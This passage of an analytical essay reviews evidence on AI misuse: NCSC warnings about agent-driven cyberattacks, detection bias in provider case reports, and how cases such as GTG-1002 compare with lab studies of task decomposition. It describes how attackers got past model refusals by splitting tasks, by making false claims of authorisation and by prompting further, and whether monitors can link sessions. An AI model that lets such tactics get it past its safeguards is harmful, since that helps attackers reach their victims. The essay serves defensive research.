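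Some evidence comes from outside the AI companies. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had observed "a marked rise" since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used agent software originally designed for testing defences. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of such attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

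The agency found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, but their activity is easy to detect for now. These findings are good evidence that attackers use agents heavily, but little evidence about whether they decompose tasks to evade safeguards, because someone running a capable open model with no refusals doesn't need to hide a task's purpose from it.

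### What case reports cannot show

Provider reports include only misuse that someone detected. Suppose 100 attackers are careless and 100 are careful, and a provider catches half of the careless ones but only 2% of the careful ones. Careless attackers will then make up 50 of its 52 cases, or about 96%, even though the two groups are the same size. Someone who asks a few harmless questions from separate accounts and combines the answers on paper is among the hardest to catch. The small number of reported cases of pure decomposition is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

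Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a research group, and one in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. Without the tips, it might have missed both or found them later.

The reports can't establish how common misuse is. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are notable and novel rather than typical. Its biology review is closer to a survey. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But it doesn't report how many were worrying, and the review covered only users it could connect to those institutions.

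Whether the model made the difference is even harder to establish. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges this by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Unlike the experiments that measured misuse uplift, Anthropic has no comparison group that attempted the same operation without Claude. A refusal apparently didn't stop the campaign against the Japanese prime minister, which shows why this comparison matters. In GTG-1002, Claude mostly ran widely available tools, so its main contribution was probably labour. That could still be decisive for a group too small to attack 30 organisations by hand.

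A provider also can't observe an operation once it moves to another service. Anthropic says it could observe only the use of Claude in GTG-1002, but suggests the case probably reflects how attackers use other advanced models. The scammers' inputs to ChatGPT indicated that the romance scam made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify the figure.

Companies also have their own reasons to publish accounts of dangerous misuse, which can make them look responsible and their models look powerful. WDBO reported that Anthropic released its 2026 report while planning to sell shares to the public, two days after one of its researchers announced he was resigning over safety concerns. The report isn't simply promotion, because it also includes embarrassing failures, such as the refusal that further prompting overcame. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish and how much evidence to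 show.

### How the cases compare with the experiments

The Iranian case is consistent with the main laboratory finding that models refuse a harmful request less reliably when it arrives in pieces. It shows that this weakness exists outside the laboratory, but not that it is as large as in laboratory tests.

Real attackers combine methods that researchers usually test separately. GTG-1002 used task decomposition and a false claim of authorisation, and other groups added stolen accounts or models from several companies. An experiment that tests only decomposition could therefore underestimate what attackers achieve. Such an experiment could also overestimate their success, because test software usually follows its plan and has a program or model to judge the result, while GTG-1002 had to check findings that Claude had sometimes made up.

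These cases give more reason to hope that monitors can link an attacker's sessions. DecompBench starts every subtask with an empty conversation, but many real operators carried notes and instructions from one session to the next. In Anthropic's influence cases, some operators reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. This fits the finding by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues that a monitor can connect prompts more easily when attackers reuse similar ones. But these cases include only operators who were caught, and others may have left fewer traces.
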